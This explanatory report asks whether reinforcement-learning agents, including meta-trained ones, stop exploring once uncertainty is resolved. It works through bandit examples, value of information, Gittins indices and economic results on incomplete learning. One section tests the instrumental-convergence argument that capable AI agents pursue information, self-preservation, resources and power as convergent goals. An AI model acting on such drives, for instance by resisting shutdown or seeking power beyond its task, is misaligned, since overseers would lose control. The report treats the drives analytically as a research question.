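# Does learned exploration stop once uncertainty is resolved?

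## Exploration, its purpose, and the claim about AI drives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Exploration means choosing actions for the information they provide as well as for their reward. An agent needs to explore to find actions better than the best one it knows, but it loses reward if it keeps trying options it already has good grounds to reject. Designers have usually handled this tradeoff by adding a mechanism such as a fixed rate of random actions or a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. But an agent can also learn to explore without any such addition, because information lets it collect more reward later. An agent of that kind seems to have a reason to stop exploring once nothing it could find out would change what it does, since further exploration would only reduce its reward.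 The question is whether trained agents do stop.

Some argue that capable AI agents with almost any goal would keep acquiring information without a natural limit. If learned exploration stops once it is no longer useful, that argument needs at least some qualification.

### A choice between two levers

A bandit is a repeated choice among levers ("arms") whose payoffs are at first unknown. Suppose there are two levers, and lever A always pays 5. Lever B also pays the same amount every time, but the agent does not know what that amount is. It gives a probability of 0.3 to 10 and 0.7 to nothing. These probabilities are the agent's belief about which task it faces. Once the agent has seen evidence, its belief is also called its posterior.

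On this belief, a pull of B gives an average reward of 3, two less than a pull of A. Pulling B is therefore a probe, an action the agent takes for information even though it looks worse than the best known action. One pull resolves the uncertainty about B. If the reward is 10, the agent stays with B, and if it is zero, the agent returns to A for good. Whether the probe is worthwhile depends on the horizon, the number of future steps that count for the agent.

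| Pulls in total | Expected reward, A throughout | Expected reward, B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 |

Many agents have a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon. This is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. With no fixed end, the probe is worthwhile in this bandit if the discount factor is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

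A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest expected reward given its prior beliefs over tasks. With three or more pulls left, it pulls B once and never probes again. With only two left, it never probes, so it learns nothing about B. This is a small case of incomplete learning, in which an agent stops exploring for good while still uncertain, and possibly wrong, about which option is best.

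### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected reward when deciding with a piece of information, minus the expected reward when deciding without it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has the standard formula. Write *a* for an action, θ for the unknown state of the world, *u* for the payoff and *s* for the signal the agent observes before acting. Then, where a best action exists,

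$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

In the first term the agent picks the best action after seeing the signal, while in the second it must pick an action without seeing it. For the two levers, an agent that knows B's reward expects 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 per pull, compared with 5 for an agent that does not know it. The information therefore adds 1.5 to the expected reward of each remaining pull. The probe lowers expected reward by 2, so the agent needs two further pulls to make up that loss, which agrees with the table.

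Suppose instead that B pays either 4 or nothing. The agent is just as unsure as before, and pulling B would reveal just as much. But A is the better lever in both cases, so the value of information is 5 − 5 = 0, and a Bayes-optimal agent never pulls B, whatever the horizon, and remains uncertain about it. Exploration can therefore end while uncertainty remains, because it depends on whether resolving that uncertainty could change a choice. In this report, "satiation" means that an agent stops exploring because further information is no longer worth what the agent would give up to get it.

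The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* says that the value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned, and that this value is the most utility an agent should give up to get the information. In the textbook's example, a perfect weather forecast raises the expected utility of an umbrella decision from 77 to 91, so the forecast is worth at most 14. *Revelation Control* (2026) states that, with a finite set of actions, extra information has zero value if and only if some policy that uses only the coarser information is already optimal for an agent that also has the finer information.

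Suppose two states are equally likely, an agent earns 1 for matching its action to the state, and a noisy signal is right with probability *q*, above one half. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* shows that the signal is worth *q* − 1/2, so if *q* is 3/4, one look is worth 1/4. A second, independent look adds nothing, because the agent keeps its choice if the signals agree and has no reason to prefer either action if they disagree. But two more looks together do help, because the majority of three signals is right 27 times in 32. An agent that considers only its next observation can therefore stop too early. It should consider everything it could still learn within its horizon.

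### How training produces exploration

Researchers don't have to program any of this into an agent. In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), they train an agent with memory on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The trainer draws a task from a task distribution (a range of tasks with their frequencies) and resets the agent's memory, which is the internal state of a recurrent network (a network that carries information forward from step to step). The agent then acts for a fixed number of steps, and at each step it receives its own last action and the reward that followed. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward, and the trainer draws the next task. After thousands of rounds, the trainer freezes the weights and tests the agent on new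 draws. Because the weights no longer change, anything the agent learns during a test is stored only in its memory.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the slow adjustment of weights the outer loop and the fast adaptation to one task the inner loop. The agent learns to explore because the outer loop maximises total reward. Early actions affect what the agent knows later, so an exploratory action that loses reward now but gains more afterwards raises the total, and training reinforces it. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent's actions influence which data it collects, so the training objective has to include cumulative reward. The objective also determines how much the reward lost while exploring matters. Beck and colleagues describe a variant in which the first few episodes do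 not count towards the total, so the agent can take risks in those episodes without lowering it.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave their agent several episodes in the same randomly generated maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching a hidden target and a small penalty for every step. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. They argue that the agent must act on its belief about which task it is in, as long as different tasks call for different strategies. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) put this more formally. They state that an optimal agent needs only the current state and its current belief over tasks, not the rest of its history.

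The clearest demonstration is a bandit task with eleven levers. Wang and colleagues set one lever to pay 5 and nine to pay 1, and shuffled the position of the good one in every episode. The eleventh lever never paid more than 1, but the exact amount showed which lever paid 5. Each episode lasted five pulls. On the first pull, the informative lever paid 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any of the others. The trained agent still pulled the informative lever first, then took the 5 on all four remaining pulls. This strategy earns an average of 20.55 per episode, while trying the ordinary levers one by one would earn 11. Wang and colleagues included a term that favoured randomness in the agent's choices, but they gradually reduced it to zero during training, so no bonus remained by the end.

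Trained agents only approximate the Bayes-optimal one. Duan and colleagues compared theirs with the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal for bandits with discounting and no fixed end. With 5 levers and 100 pulls, the trained agent and the rule scored about the same, 78.7 and 78.3. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the agent scored 438.9 and the rule 463.7. A network of the same design trained to copy the rule's choices did match it, which suggests that the weakness was in the reinforcement learning rather than the network.

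Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for exploration to appear in this way: recurring tasks, memory, and training that credits an action with its distant consequences. They fine-tuned a small language model on three-lever bandits and scored it from 0 (random play) to 1 (play by someone who knows the best lever). The agent scored 0.70 when a task lasted 30 rounds on average and 0.04 when it lasted one round. Cutting the memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 lowered the score to −0.05. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because they measure reward, not how often the agent explored. An agent whose task changes every round can't use what it learns, so it would score low however much it explored.

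Rentschler and Roberts's third condition proved unnecessary in the bandits, where agents trained only on the current round's reward still varied their choices at first and settled down later. They suggest that the network's outputs shift with its recent history in a way that mimics random draws from a belief, though they have not established the mechanism. In a small grid-shaped maze, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. So training may produce some exploration for reasons other than its effect on later reward. If so, the value of information would be a poor guide to when that exploration ends.

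### The claim about drives

The claim under test is one of several arguments about instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro and Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates. Bostrom defines a convergent goal as one whose attainment raises an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Information is a standard example, along with self-preservation, resources and cognitive self-enhancement, and Tarsney treats it as a way of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. The definition does not specify how much information such an agent would seek, or for how long. Evidence that exploration stops once uncertainty is resolved would challenge only the strong reading, on which the seeking has no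 natural end.

An agent could behave in line with this conclusion without reasoning its way to it. If a trainer uses many tasks with different rewards, opening moves that reveal the task are repeatedly useful, and the agent may learn a general habit of exploring first. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reports evidence of a similar effect in an agent's internal reward function. The researchers tuned this function across many lifetimes to maximise the return over each lifetime, and found that a reward for seeking information can emerge if it is useful for solving the tasks. This blurs the distinction between instrumental curiosity, which seeks information as a means to another goal, and terminal curiosity, which values information for itself. An agent that learns from an internal reward for information is closer to the terminal kind, even though the reward arose because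 it was useful, and it might well keep seeking information after doing so stops being useful.

### What "stops exploring" can mean

In the narrowest sense, an agent stops exploring when it makes no more probes within the current task. Experimenters can measure this directly, at least in small bandits, where they can work out from the record of pulls what the agent should believe and which lever should look best. They also have to show that the stopping is evidence-driven, meaning that the agent stops because of what it has learned and not because of elapsed time or a deadline. The eleven-lever bandit cannot separate the two, because the first pull always reveals everything and the network also received the step number as an input, so a fixed routine would leave the same record. A search task is better because the agent may find the target early or late. Humplik and colleagues show an agent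 looking for a hidden target on a semicircle, sweeping the stretches it has not yet visited until it finds the target. (Their agent had help from a separate network trained to infer the task.) Stopping on evidence does not guarantee a good result, however. Rentschler and Roberts report that some of their maze agents found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, which may have left a shorter route undiscovered.

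Exploration stops in a broader sense if the agent no longer probes even when a new task arrives. The agent of Wang and colleagues does not stop in this sense. It has to pull the informative lever again in each new episode, and does, because its memory is blank and the good lever has moved. Experiments can also measure this kind of stopping, but in the usual design the agent cannot learn that probing has become pointless in general. To learn that, it would need a memory that persists from task to task and a run of tasks with the same answer. The agent of Duan and colleagues meets these conditions in part, since it keeps its memory between episodes in one maze but loses it when the maze changes.

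In the broadest sense, stopping means that no interest in information remains. Standard experiments do little to test this. When an agent settles on a lever, only its memory has changed; its weights are the same, and so is whatever disposition made it probe. To look for a remaining interest, an experimenter would have to offer information with no bearing on reward and see whether the agent gives up some reward to get it. The sacrifice is necessary because a pure reward-maximiser might also take useless information if doing so didn't reduce its reward. An ordinary bandit task includes no such offer, so when probing ends, the agent may have lost all interest in the other levers, or it may still have an interest that the best lever's reward outweighs.

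## Why a reward-maximising agent stops, sometimes too soon

Decision theorists can calculate exactly when an agent that cares only about reward should stop probing. Such an agent often stops before it knows which option is best. The two-lever example in the previous section didn't show this, because one pull of lever B revealed everything about it. Most options are noisier, so a good one can give poor results several times in a row, and the agent has to decide how long to keep trying it.

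### The belief as part of the state

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. If the agent does not know which task it faces, its best action depends on everything it has seen so far. The problem still fits the model if each state combines what the agent can observe with its posterior over tasks, as in the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process that Beck and colleagues describe. The posterior is the agent's belief about which task it faces, and an optimal agent needs nothing else from its history.

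Write *s* for the observable state, *b* for the belief and γ for the discount factor. The value of a situation, meaning the most discounted reward the agent can expect from it, then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_b\left[\,r+\gamma V(s',b')\mid s,a\,\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, and *b′* is the agent's belief after a Bayesian update on what it saw. The equation contains no bonus for information. If two actions give the same reward and lead to the same observable state, their values can differ only through *b′*, which affects total reward only through the agent's later choices.

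This also explains why some information is worthless, as it was for the lever that gave a reward of either 4 or nothing. The beliefs an agent might hold after an observation average out to the belief it holds now, and the expected reward of any fixed plan is a linear function of the belief. So if one plan is best under every possible later belief, the average value of those beliefs equals the value of the present one.

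### Quitting a noisy lever

Suppose a safe lever gives an average reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. A second lever gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is 0.7 if the lever is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and the agent initially assigns equal probability to each case. The discount factor is 0.9.

The belief is easiest to follow as odds, the probability that the lever is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The odds start at 1. A success is 7/3 times as likely from a good lever as from a bad one, so each success multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. A success and a failure cancel out, so the agent needs to remember only its net failures (failures minus successes).

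To find when it should quit, consider an agent that is about to give up on the lever and wonders whether to grant it one more trial. The trial lasts until the agent has one more net failure than it has now, and then the agent goes back to the safe lever for good. Let τ be the number of pulls this takes, and let φ be the expected value of γ^τ, the discount that applies when the trial ends. (If the trial never ends, this discount counts as zero.) For a lever that succeeds with probability *p*,

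$$\varphi=\gamma\left[(1-p)+p\,\varphi^2\right]$$

because a failure on the next pull ends the trial at once, while a success leaves the agent two net failures away from the end. The smaller root of this equation is the right one. It gives φ_H = 0.345 for the good lever and φ_L = 0.805 for the bad one. Trials of a bad lever tend to end quickly, so they suffer less discounting.

During the trial a good lever earns 0.2 more per pull than the safe lever, and a bad one earns 0.2 less. The expected discounted number of pulls is (1 − φ)/(1 − γ). If *b* is the probability that the lever is good, the trial changes the agent's expected reward by

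$$\frac{0.2}{1-\gamma}\left[\,b(1-\varphi_H)-(1-b)(1-\varphi_L)\,\right]$$

This is positive when the odds *b*/(1 − *b*) exceed (1 − φ_L)/(1 − φ_H), so the agent should quit when the odds fall below that ratio. The two 0.2s cancel because the safe lever's expected reward is exactly halfway between those of the good and bad levers. If a trial fails this test, planning a longer stay doesn't make it worthwhile. Any plan to hold out for several more net failures is a chain of such trials, each starting from lower odds than the last, so if the first isn't worth making, the later ones aren't either.

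With these numbers, the cutoff is 0.195/0.655, or 0.298. After one net failure, the odds that the noisy lever is better are 3/7, or 0.429, and the agent carries on. After two, they are 9/49, or 0.184, and it quits, even though it still gives the noisy lever a 15.5% chance of being better. Pulling the safe lever provides no information about the noisy one, so the agent's belief stays the same and it never goes back.

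The Bellman equation gives the same answer and shows what the agent gains by exploring. After one net failure, a pull of the noisy lever yields 0.42 on average, 0.08 less than the safe lever, so the pull is a probe. With probability 0.42 it succeeds and brings the odds back to even, a position worth 0.529 more than taking the safe lever for ever. That prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.42 × 0.529 = 0.20 today, well above the 0.08 the agent gives up. After two net failures, the pull yields 0.138 less than the safe lever on average. A success would only bring the agent back to one net failure, where its advantage is 0.12, and that prospect is worth just 0.04 today, too little to make up for the loss.

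The agent always reaches two net failures on a bad lever eventually, after five pulls on average. It reaches them on a good lever with probability (3/7)², so it abandons a good lever about 18% of the time. From then on it loses 0.2 per pull and never learns that the lever was good.

The agent sometimes abandons a good lever because more patience would lower its expected total reward. An agent that knew the lever's type from the start would have an expected discounted total of 6, compared with 5.53 for this one. Of the 0.47 shortfall, about 0.35 comes from pulling bad levers and 0.12 from abandoning good ones. With more patience, the agent would abandon fewer good levers, but it would lose more reward by pulling bad ones for longer.

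### The Gittins index

An agent with one uncertain lever needs a single cutoff, but with several it also has to compare them with each other, and the number of possible beliefs grows very fast. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives a formula for the number of calculations needed to solve the Bellman equation directly. For three levers and 100 steps, the result is more than a billion.

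In 1974, Gittins and Jones found a much shorter method, which scores each lever separately. The score, now known as the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payment per pull that would leave an agent indifferent between taking the payment for ever and trying the lever while being free to switch to the payment later. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) describe the principle as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The agent computes every lever's index, pulls the lever with the highest index, updates that lever's index and repeats. By Villar and colleagues' formula, this takes 4,851 calculations for 100 steps, however many levers there are.

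In symbols,

$$G(b)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

where τ is now any rule for when to let go of the lever, as long as the rule uses only results the agent has already seen. The ratio is an average reward per pull, with later pulls discounted. The agent can leave early when results are poor and stay when they are good, so the best rule achieves an average at least as high as the lever's expected payment. The excess is a bonus for uncertainty.

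For the noisy lever, the best rule is the trial described above, so the same values of φ give the index:

| Net failures | Chance that the lever is good | Expected payment | Gittins index | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (two net successes) | 84.5% | 0.638 | 0.679 | 0.041 |
| −1 | 70.0% | 0.580 | 0.655 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.420 | 0.536 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 0.362 | 0.453 | 0.091 |

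The agent quits at two net failures because the index has dropped below the safe lever's 0.5. The bonus shrinks as the agent becomes more certain in either direction, but not with every pull. The first failure raises it slightly, and a success followed by a failure leaves it unchanged because the agent's belief returns to what it was.

An agent usually allows for many possible success rates, so even equal numbers of successes and failures narrow its belief. Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for a lever whose success rate could at first be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, using a discount factor of 0.99. The expected payment is 0.5 before any pulls and returns to 0.5 whenever successes and failures are equal, but the index falls from 0.870 at the start to 0.784 after one of each, 0.695 after three of each and 0.650 after five of each. The bonus, which is the index minus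 the expected payment, therefore drops from 0.37 to 0.15. The bonus can also reverse a ranking. A lever with one success and two failures has an expected payment of only 0.4, but its index of 0.673 ranks it above the lever with five of each.

The bonus comes from the chance that further results will change the agent's mind. Once the agent has seen a lever many times, a few more pulls can hardly change its estimate, so the option to leave it is worth little. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows more generally that, when rewards follow a bell curve with known spread, the index never falls as the agent's initial uncertainty about the average reward increases.

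Scully and Terenin prove that, when rewards are bounded and discounted, a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an option with the highest index. The result requires that the options be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others, and that an option not change while the agent leaves it alone. The eleven-lever task of Wang and colleagues breaks the first condition. An agent following the index would never pull the informative lever there, because the index scores a lever by its own rewards, and that lever's reward is always lower than the average reward from the others. The index accounts exactly for satiation when options are independent, but it leaves out the value of trying one option solely to learn about another.

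### Stopping because time is running out

A fixed deadline breaks the second condition, since the number of pulls left falls whichever lever the agent chooses. For this case, Villar and colleagues use a modified score, the Whittle index, which limits the trial to the pulls that remain. For the untried lever with an expected payment of 0.5, the index is 0.856 with 80 pulls left, 0.811 with 40 left and exactly 0.5 on the last pull, when the agent can no longer use anything it learns.

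Having fewer pulls left can change the agent's choice without any new evidence. With 80 pulls left, the lever with one success and two failures still scores higher than the one with five of each, by 0.655 to 0.638. With 40 left, it scores 0.6067 against 0.6075, and the agent prefers the familiar lever. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) gives approximations to the finite-horizon index in which the exploration term depends on the logarithm of (*T* − *t*)/*N*, where *T* − *t* is the number of steps left and *N* is the number of times the agent has pulled the lever. The term therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates and as time passes.

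If the discount factor is constant and there is no deadline, the index depends only on what the agent has seen. Experiments on trained agents nearly always use episodes of fixed length, so the deadline can also affect when an agent stops. To separate this effect from stopping driven by evidence, an experimenter can compare agents that have seen different evidence by the same step.

### Stopping is not the same as knowing

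The agent that quits the noisy lever is still uncertain about it, and information about the lever still has value. Learning the lever's true type without having to pull it would be worth 0.31, because there is a 15.5% chance that the agent would gain 0.2 per pull from then on. But the agent can only find out by pulling the lever, which loses 0.138 on average each time and gives only weak evidence. It stops because this loss outweighs the value of the evidence, and it would start again if it could get the same evidence with a small enough loss.

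Probing can also stop before the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the noisy lever succeeds on its first two pulls. Its expected payment is now 0.638, higher than the safe lever's, so the agent no longer needs the bonus to choose it. The agent pulls the lever for the money and keeps learning from the results. If the lever is good and doesn't have an unlucky run of failures, the agent's belief gets closer and closer to certainty long after its last probe. Such a run could still take the belief below even odds, and then the agent would start probing again.

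Some uncertainty is also not worth resolving. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with two closed boxes and an open box that holds 10. The agent can pay 1 to look inside each closed box, but may keep the contents of only one of the three. The first closed box is equally likely to hold 14 or nothing, and the second has a one-in-five chance of holding 18 and is otherwise empty. The index of a closed box is the amount already in hand at which looking inside just breaks even, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. The best policy is to open the second box, stop if it holds 18, and otherwise open the first. An agent that already had 13.5 in hand would open neither, even though it knew the second box had a one-in-five chance of holding 18.

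The same thing happens on a larger scale in clinical trials, where doctors want both to treat patients well and to learn which treatment is better. Villar and colleagues simulated trials with 148 patients and two treatments, one that worked for 30% of patients and one that worked for 50%. When the Gittins index was used to choose each patient's treatment, 86% of patients received the better one and, on average, 70.2 of the 148 recovered. Random assignment in equal numbers led to 59.2 recoveries, and giving everyone the better treatment would have led to 74. But the difference between the treatments was detected in only 36% of the trials that used the index, compared with 81% of those with equal assignment. So few patients had received the worse treatment that the data often could not prove it was worse.

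So a trained agent that settles on the wrong lever may have done exactly what the best possible policy would do with the same evidence. A fair evaluation compares it with the Bayes-optimal agent on the same sequence of results, rather than with an observer who knows the right answer.

### The economics of incomplete learning

Economists came to this problem by studying how sellers set prices. A seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price can learn about it only by charging different prices, and an informative price may lose money. Economists asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy will eventually learn the true relationship.

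Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) answered the question for a seller with a finite list of prices, an endless series of customers and a discount factor. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises the answer as "in general negative". Each price works like a lever, and the seller can give up on the best price after a run of bad luck, as the agent above gives up on a good lever.

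Even an optimal agent may never learn the truth when its actions aren't limited to a finite list. The finite list could matter because, as Loertscher and McLennan (2020) point out in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, any experiment with discrete actions may sacrifice at least some minimum amount of reward. A seller who could adjust prices by tiny amounts could run tiny experiments, lose almost no revenue, and might then have no reason ever to stop. But McLennan (1984) modelled a seller who can charge any price in a range and knows that one of two straight-line demand curves is the true one, and showed that, for some pairs of curves, even the optimal policy has a positive probability of never finding out which.

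A seller can stop learning at the price where two possible demand curves cross. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. Both formulas give one half at a price of 1, so whether a customer buys at that price is no evidence for either curve. Suppose the seller thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first and considers only the next customer. The price with the highest expected revenue is then exactly 1. The seller charges it, learns nothing, and so keeps charging it, remaining two-thirds sure of the second curve for ever. If the first curve is the true one, the best price is 0.78 and the seller loses about 8% of the achievable revenue on every customer. If the second is, the best price is 1.33 and the loss is about 6%.

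That seller is shortsighted, but foresight only partly solves the problem. In McLennan's model the seller takes future revenue into account, yet the uninformative price can still act as a barrier between the seller's initial belief and the truth, because the optimal experiments are never informative enough to move the belief past it.

Loertscher and McLennan later found a second mechanism, which works with any finite number of possible truths. Near the belief at which the uninformative action looks best, the agent's actions reveal little, so its belief moves in steps that shrink as it gets closer. For example, if one result halves the remaining distance and the next increases it by half, the agent ends up at three quarters of the original distance. Under suitable conditions this draws the belief in, and the agent's learning fades out instead of stopping at a particular time. They prove that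 such traps persist when the agent values the future, as long as its discount factor is small enough. With a discount factor close to 1, staying near the uninformative action is generally a mistake, and the best policy jumps from one side of it to the other.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that under general conditions the agent's beliefs settle to a limit, and that an agent following the optimal policy learns the whole truth in some problems but not in others. Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) also studied the question for fairly general sets of actions, in an endless problem with discounting. Bose, Magdalinos and Makris (2021), in *Learning with endogenous information*, conclude from this literature that in the long run a rational agent takes every profitable chance to learn, but may still stop before reaching the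 truth because further experimenting would lose more than it gains.

In a bandit with independent levers, an agent that discounts the future at all, however patient, has a positive probability of settling on a lever that is not the best, and it is right to do so given what it knows. Francetich and Kreps (2019) state this as the usual result in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, analysed a general bandit in which the agent's belief about a lever changes only when it pulls that lever. According to Bose and colleagues, that analysis showed that the Gittins index gives the optimal strategy and that discounting leads to incomplete learning.

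Francetich and Kreps also prove a result that nearly answers whether an ideal agent stops exploring. Their agent has a finite set of actions and a finite set of hypotheses, one of which is true, and it discounts future rewards. Under the optimal policy, its beliefs converge with probability 1, and after some date it chooses only actions that maximise immediate reward under the limiting belief. From then on it gives up no immediate reward for information, except possibly when choosing between actions that are tied under that belief. The proof assumes that the world's probabilities stay fixed. It does not show when this date arrives, and the agent may have settled on the wrong belief.

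### When the agent does learn the truth

These results depend largely on discounting. If an agent maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future, no finite period of experimenting lowers that average, so it can keep checking. Francetich and Kreps describe a simple schedule in which the agent tries everything at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and chooses whatever looks best the rest of the time. The experiments never end, but they become so rare that the reward lost to them per step tends to zero. With probability 1 the agent learns the truth, and its average reward approaches the highest possible.

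The change from one case to the other is gradual. Francetich and Kreps show that as the discount factor approaches 1, the value of the optimal policy approaches what an agent that knew the truth would earn. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent with the noisy lever gives up after four net failures instead of two, and abandons a good lever about 3% of the time instead of 18%.

An agent can also learn the truth completely because it cannot avoid doing so. If every action it might reasonably choose gives different results under different hypotheses, it will learn which hypothesis is true just by seeking reward. Harrison and colleagues prove this for sellers who keep their prices a minimum distance from the uninformative price. These sellers' beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast. Harrison and colleagues adjust the shortsighted policy in two ways to keep this distance. Under either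 version, the expected total loss, compared with a seller who knew the demand curve, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

Finally, an agent may receive information whatever it chooses. Bose and colleagues study a firm that receives a series of opportunities to innovate and does not know how its past decisions affect the quality of later opportunities. The firm sees how good each opportunity is before deciding whether to take it, so it keeps receiving evidence even when it declines. They prove that the firm's beliefs converge on the truth exponentially fast. In a bandit, by contrast, an abandoned lever produces no further evidence, so an agent that gives up on a good lever cannot discover its mistake.

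## What theory says would keep exploration going

An ideal agent with a fixed task and discounted rewards eventually stops exploring. A longer horizon or a larger set of options delays that point, though often by less than one might expect. Endless exploration usually requires something else, such as a task that keeps changing or a standard of success other than discounted reward. Even an agent that values information for its own sake can stop exploring once it has nothing left to learn.

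### A longer horizon

In the previous section, the agent with the noisy lever quit after two net failures when its discount factor γ was 0.9. The same cutoff formula gives the quitting point for more patient agents. The rough horizon in the table is 1/(1 − γ), the total weight the agent gives to all its pulls.

| Discount factor | Rough horizon (pulls) | Net failures before quitting | Average pulls of a bad lever | Chance of abandoning a good lever |
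|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7 | 17.5 | 0.27% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 10 | 25 | 0.02% |

The number of net failures an agent tolerates before quitting grows far more slowly than its horizon. Each net failure multiplies the odds that the lever is good by 3/7, so a short run of bad results makes them tiny, while the benefit of finding a good lever grows only in proportion to the horizon. When γ is close to 1, the agent quits once the odds fall to about 4.4 × (1 − γ). An agent that looks ten times as far ahead therefore keeps going until the odds are ten times lower, which takes only 2.7 more net failures. With a horizon of a million pulls, the agent would still quit at 15 net failures, which takes fewer than 40 pulls of a bad lever on average.

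A more patient agent explores for longer, but exploration takes up a much smaller share of its time. Testing a bad lever uses about half of the rough horizon at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.25% at 0.9999.

### More options to try

Suppose the agent has a safe lever that always pays 0.5 and *K* levers it has never tried. Each untried lever independently has a 0.1 probability of being one that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays 0.

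With *n* steps left, pulling an untried lever pays 0.1 on average, which is 0.4 less than the safe lever. But there is a 10% chance that the agent will gain an extra 0.5 on each of the remaining *n* − 1 steps. The probe therefore changes the expected total by

$$0.05\,(n-1)-0.4$$

This is zero with nine steps left and positive with ten or more. Having other levers to try next does not lower the ten-step threshold, because the agent would reach them with even fewer steps left.

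With 100 steps and 5 untried levers, the agent makes at most 5 probes. In 41% of runs, it finds a lever that yields 1. In the other 59%, it rules out all five and spends the last 95 steps on the safe lever. With 200 levers, the agent can keep probing until fewer than ten steps remain. That allows at most 91 probes, so adding another 200 levers would not change its behavior. It makes only about 10 probes on average because a success ends the search, and fewer than one run in 10,000 reaches the 91st probe.

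When the search ends, the agent has typically left about 190 levers untried and is as uncertain about them as it was at the start. Resolving that uncertainty would gain the agent nothing, since none of the levers can yield more than 1.

The result depends on this ceiling. Suppose each untried lever also has a 1% chance of paying 2. Once the agent has found a lever that pays 1, each further probe loses it 0.88 on average but has a 1% chance of gaining it 1 on every remaining step. The probe is worthwhile only if at least 90 steps remain. An agent with 50 steps left stops, while one with 10,000 steps and plenty of levers makes about 100 more probes on average. If payoffs had no maximum, the agent might keep searching after every success, as long as it had enough time to benefit from finding something better.

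### Tasks that change

So far, whatever the agent learned about a lever has stayed true. Now suppose that after each step, with probability *s*, a new lever replaces the uncertain one without any sign of the change. Each new lever has a 0.3 probability of being one that pays 1 on every pull, and otherwise it pays 0 on every pull. The safe lever still pays 0.5. The agent knows all these numbers and maximises its long-run average reward.

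A pull that pays 0 tells the agent that the lever is bad at that moment. As time passes, this knowledge becomes less reliable. After *k* steps, the chance that a good lever is now in place is

$$b_k=0.3\left[1-(1-s)^k\right]$$

A good lever gives way to a bad one with probability *d* = 0.7*s* per step, so it lasts for 1/*d* pulls on average. Suppose the agent always returns to the lever *k* steps after seeing a 0, and stays for as long as it pays 1. Each cycle then includes exactly one 0, which loses 0.5 compared with the safe lever, and an average of *b_k*/*d* ones, each of which gains 0.5. The agent's average gain per step over the safe lever is

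$$g(k)=\frac{0.5\,(b_k/d-1)}{k+b_k/d}$$

Choosing *k* to maximise this gives the best time to return:

| Chance of a new lever per step | Best time to return after a 0 | Chance that the lever is then good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0% |
| 0.001 | 83 steps | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 27 steps | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 20% |
| 0.43 or more | The agent never tries the lever at all | – |

If the lever never changes, one probe resolves the uncertainty. If it changes occasionally, the agent keeps probing indefinitely, and waits less time between probes when changes are more frequent. Above a rate of 3/7 per step, a good lever doesn't stay good long enough to justify searching for it, so the best policy is not to probe.

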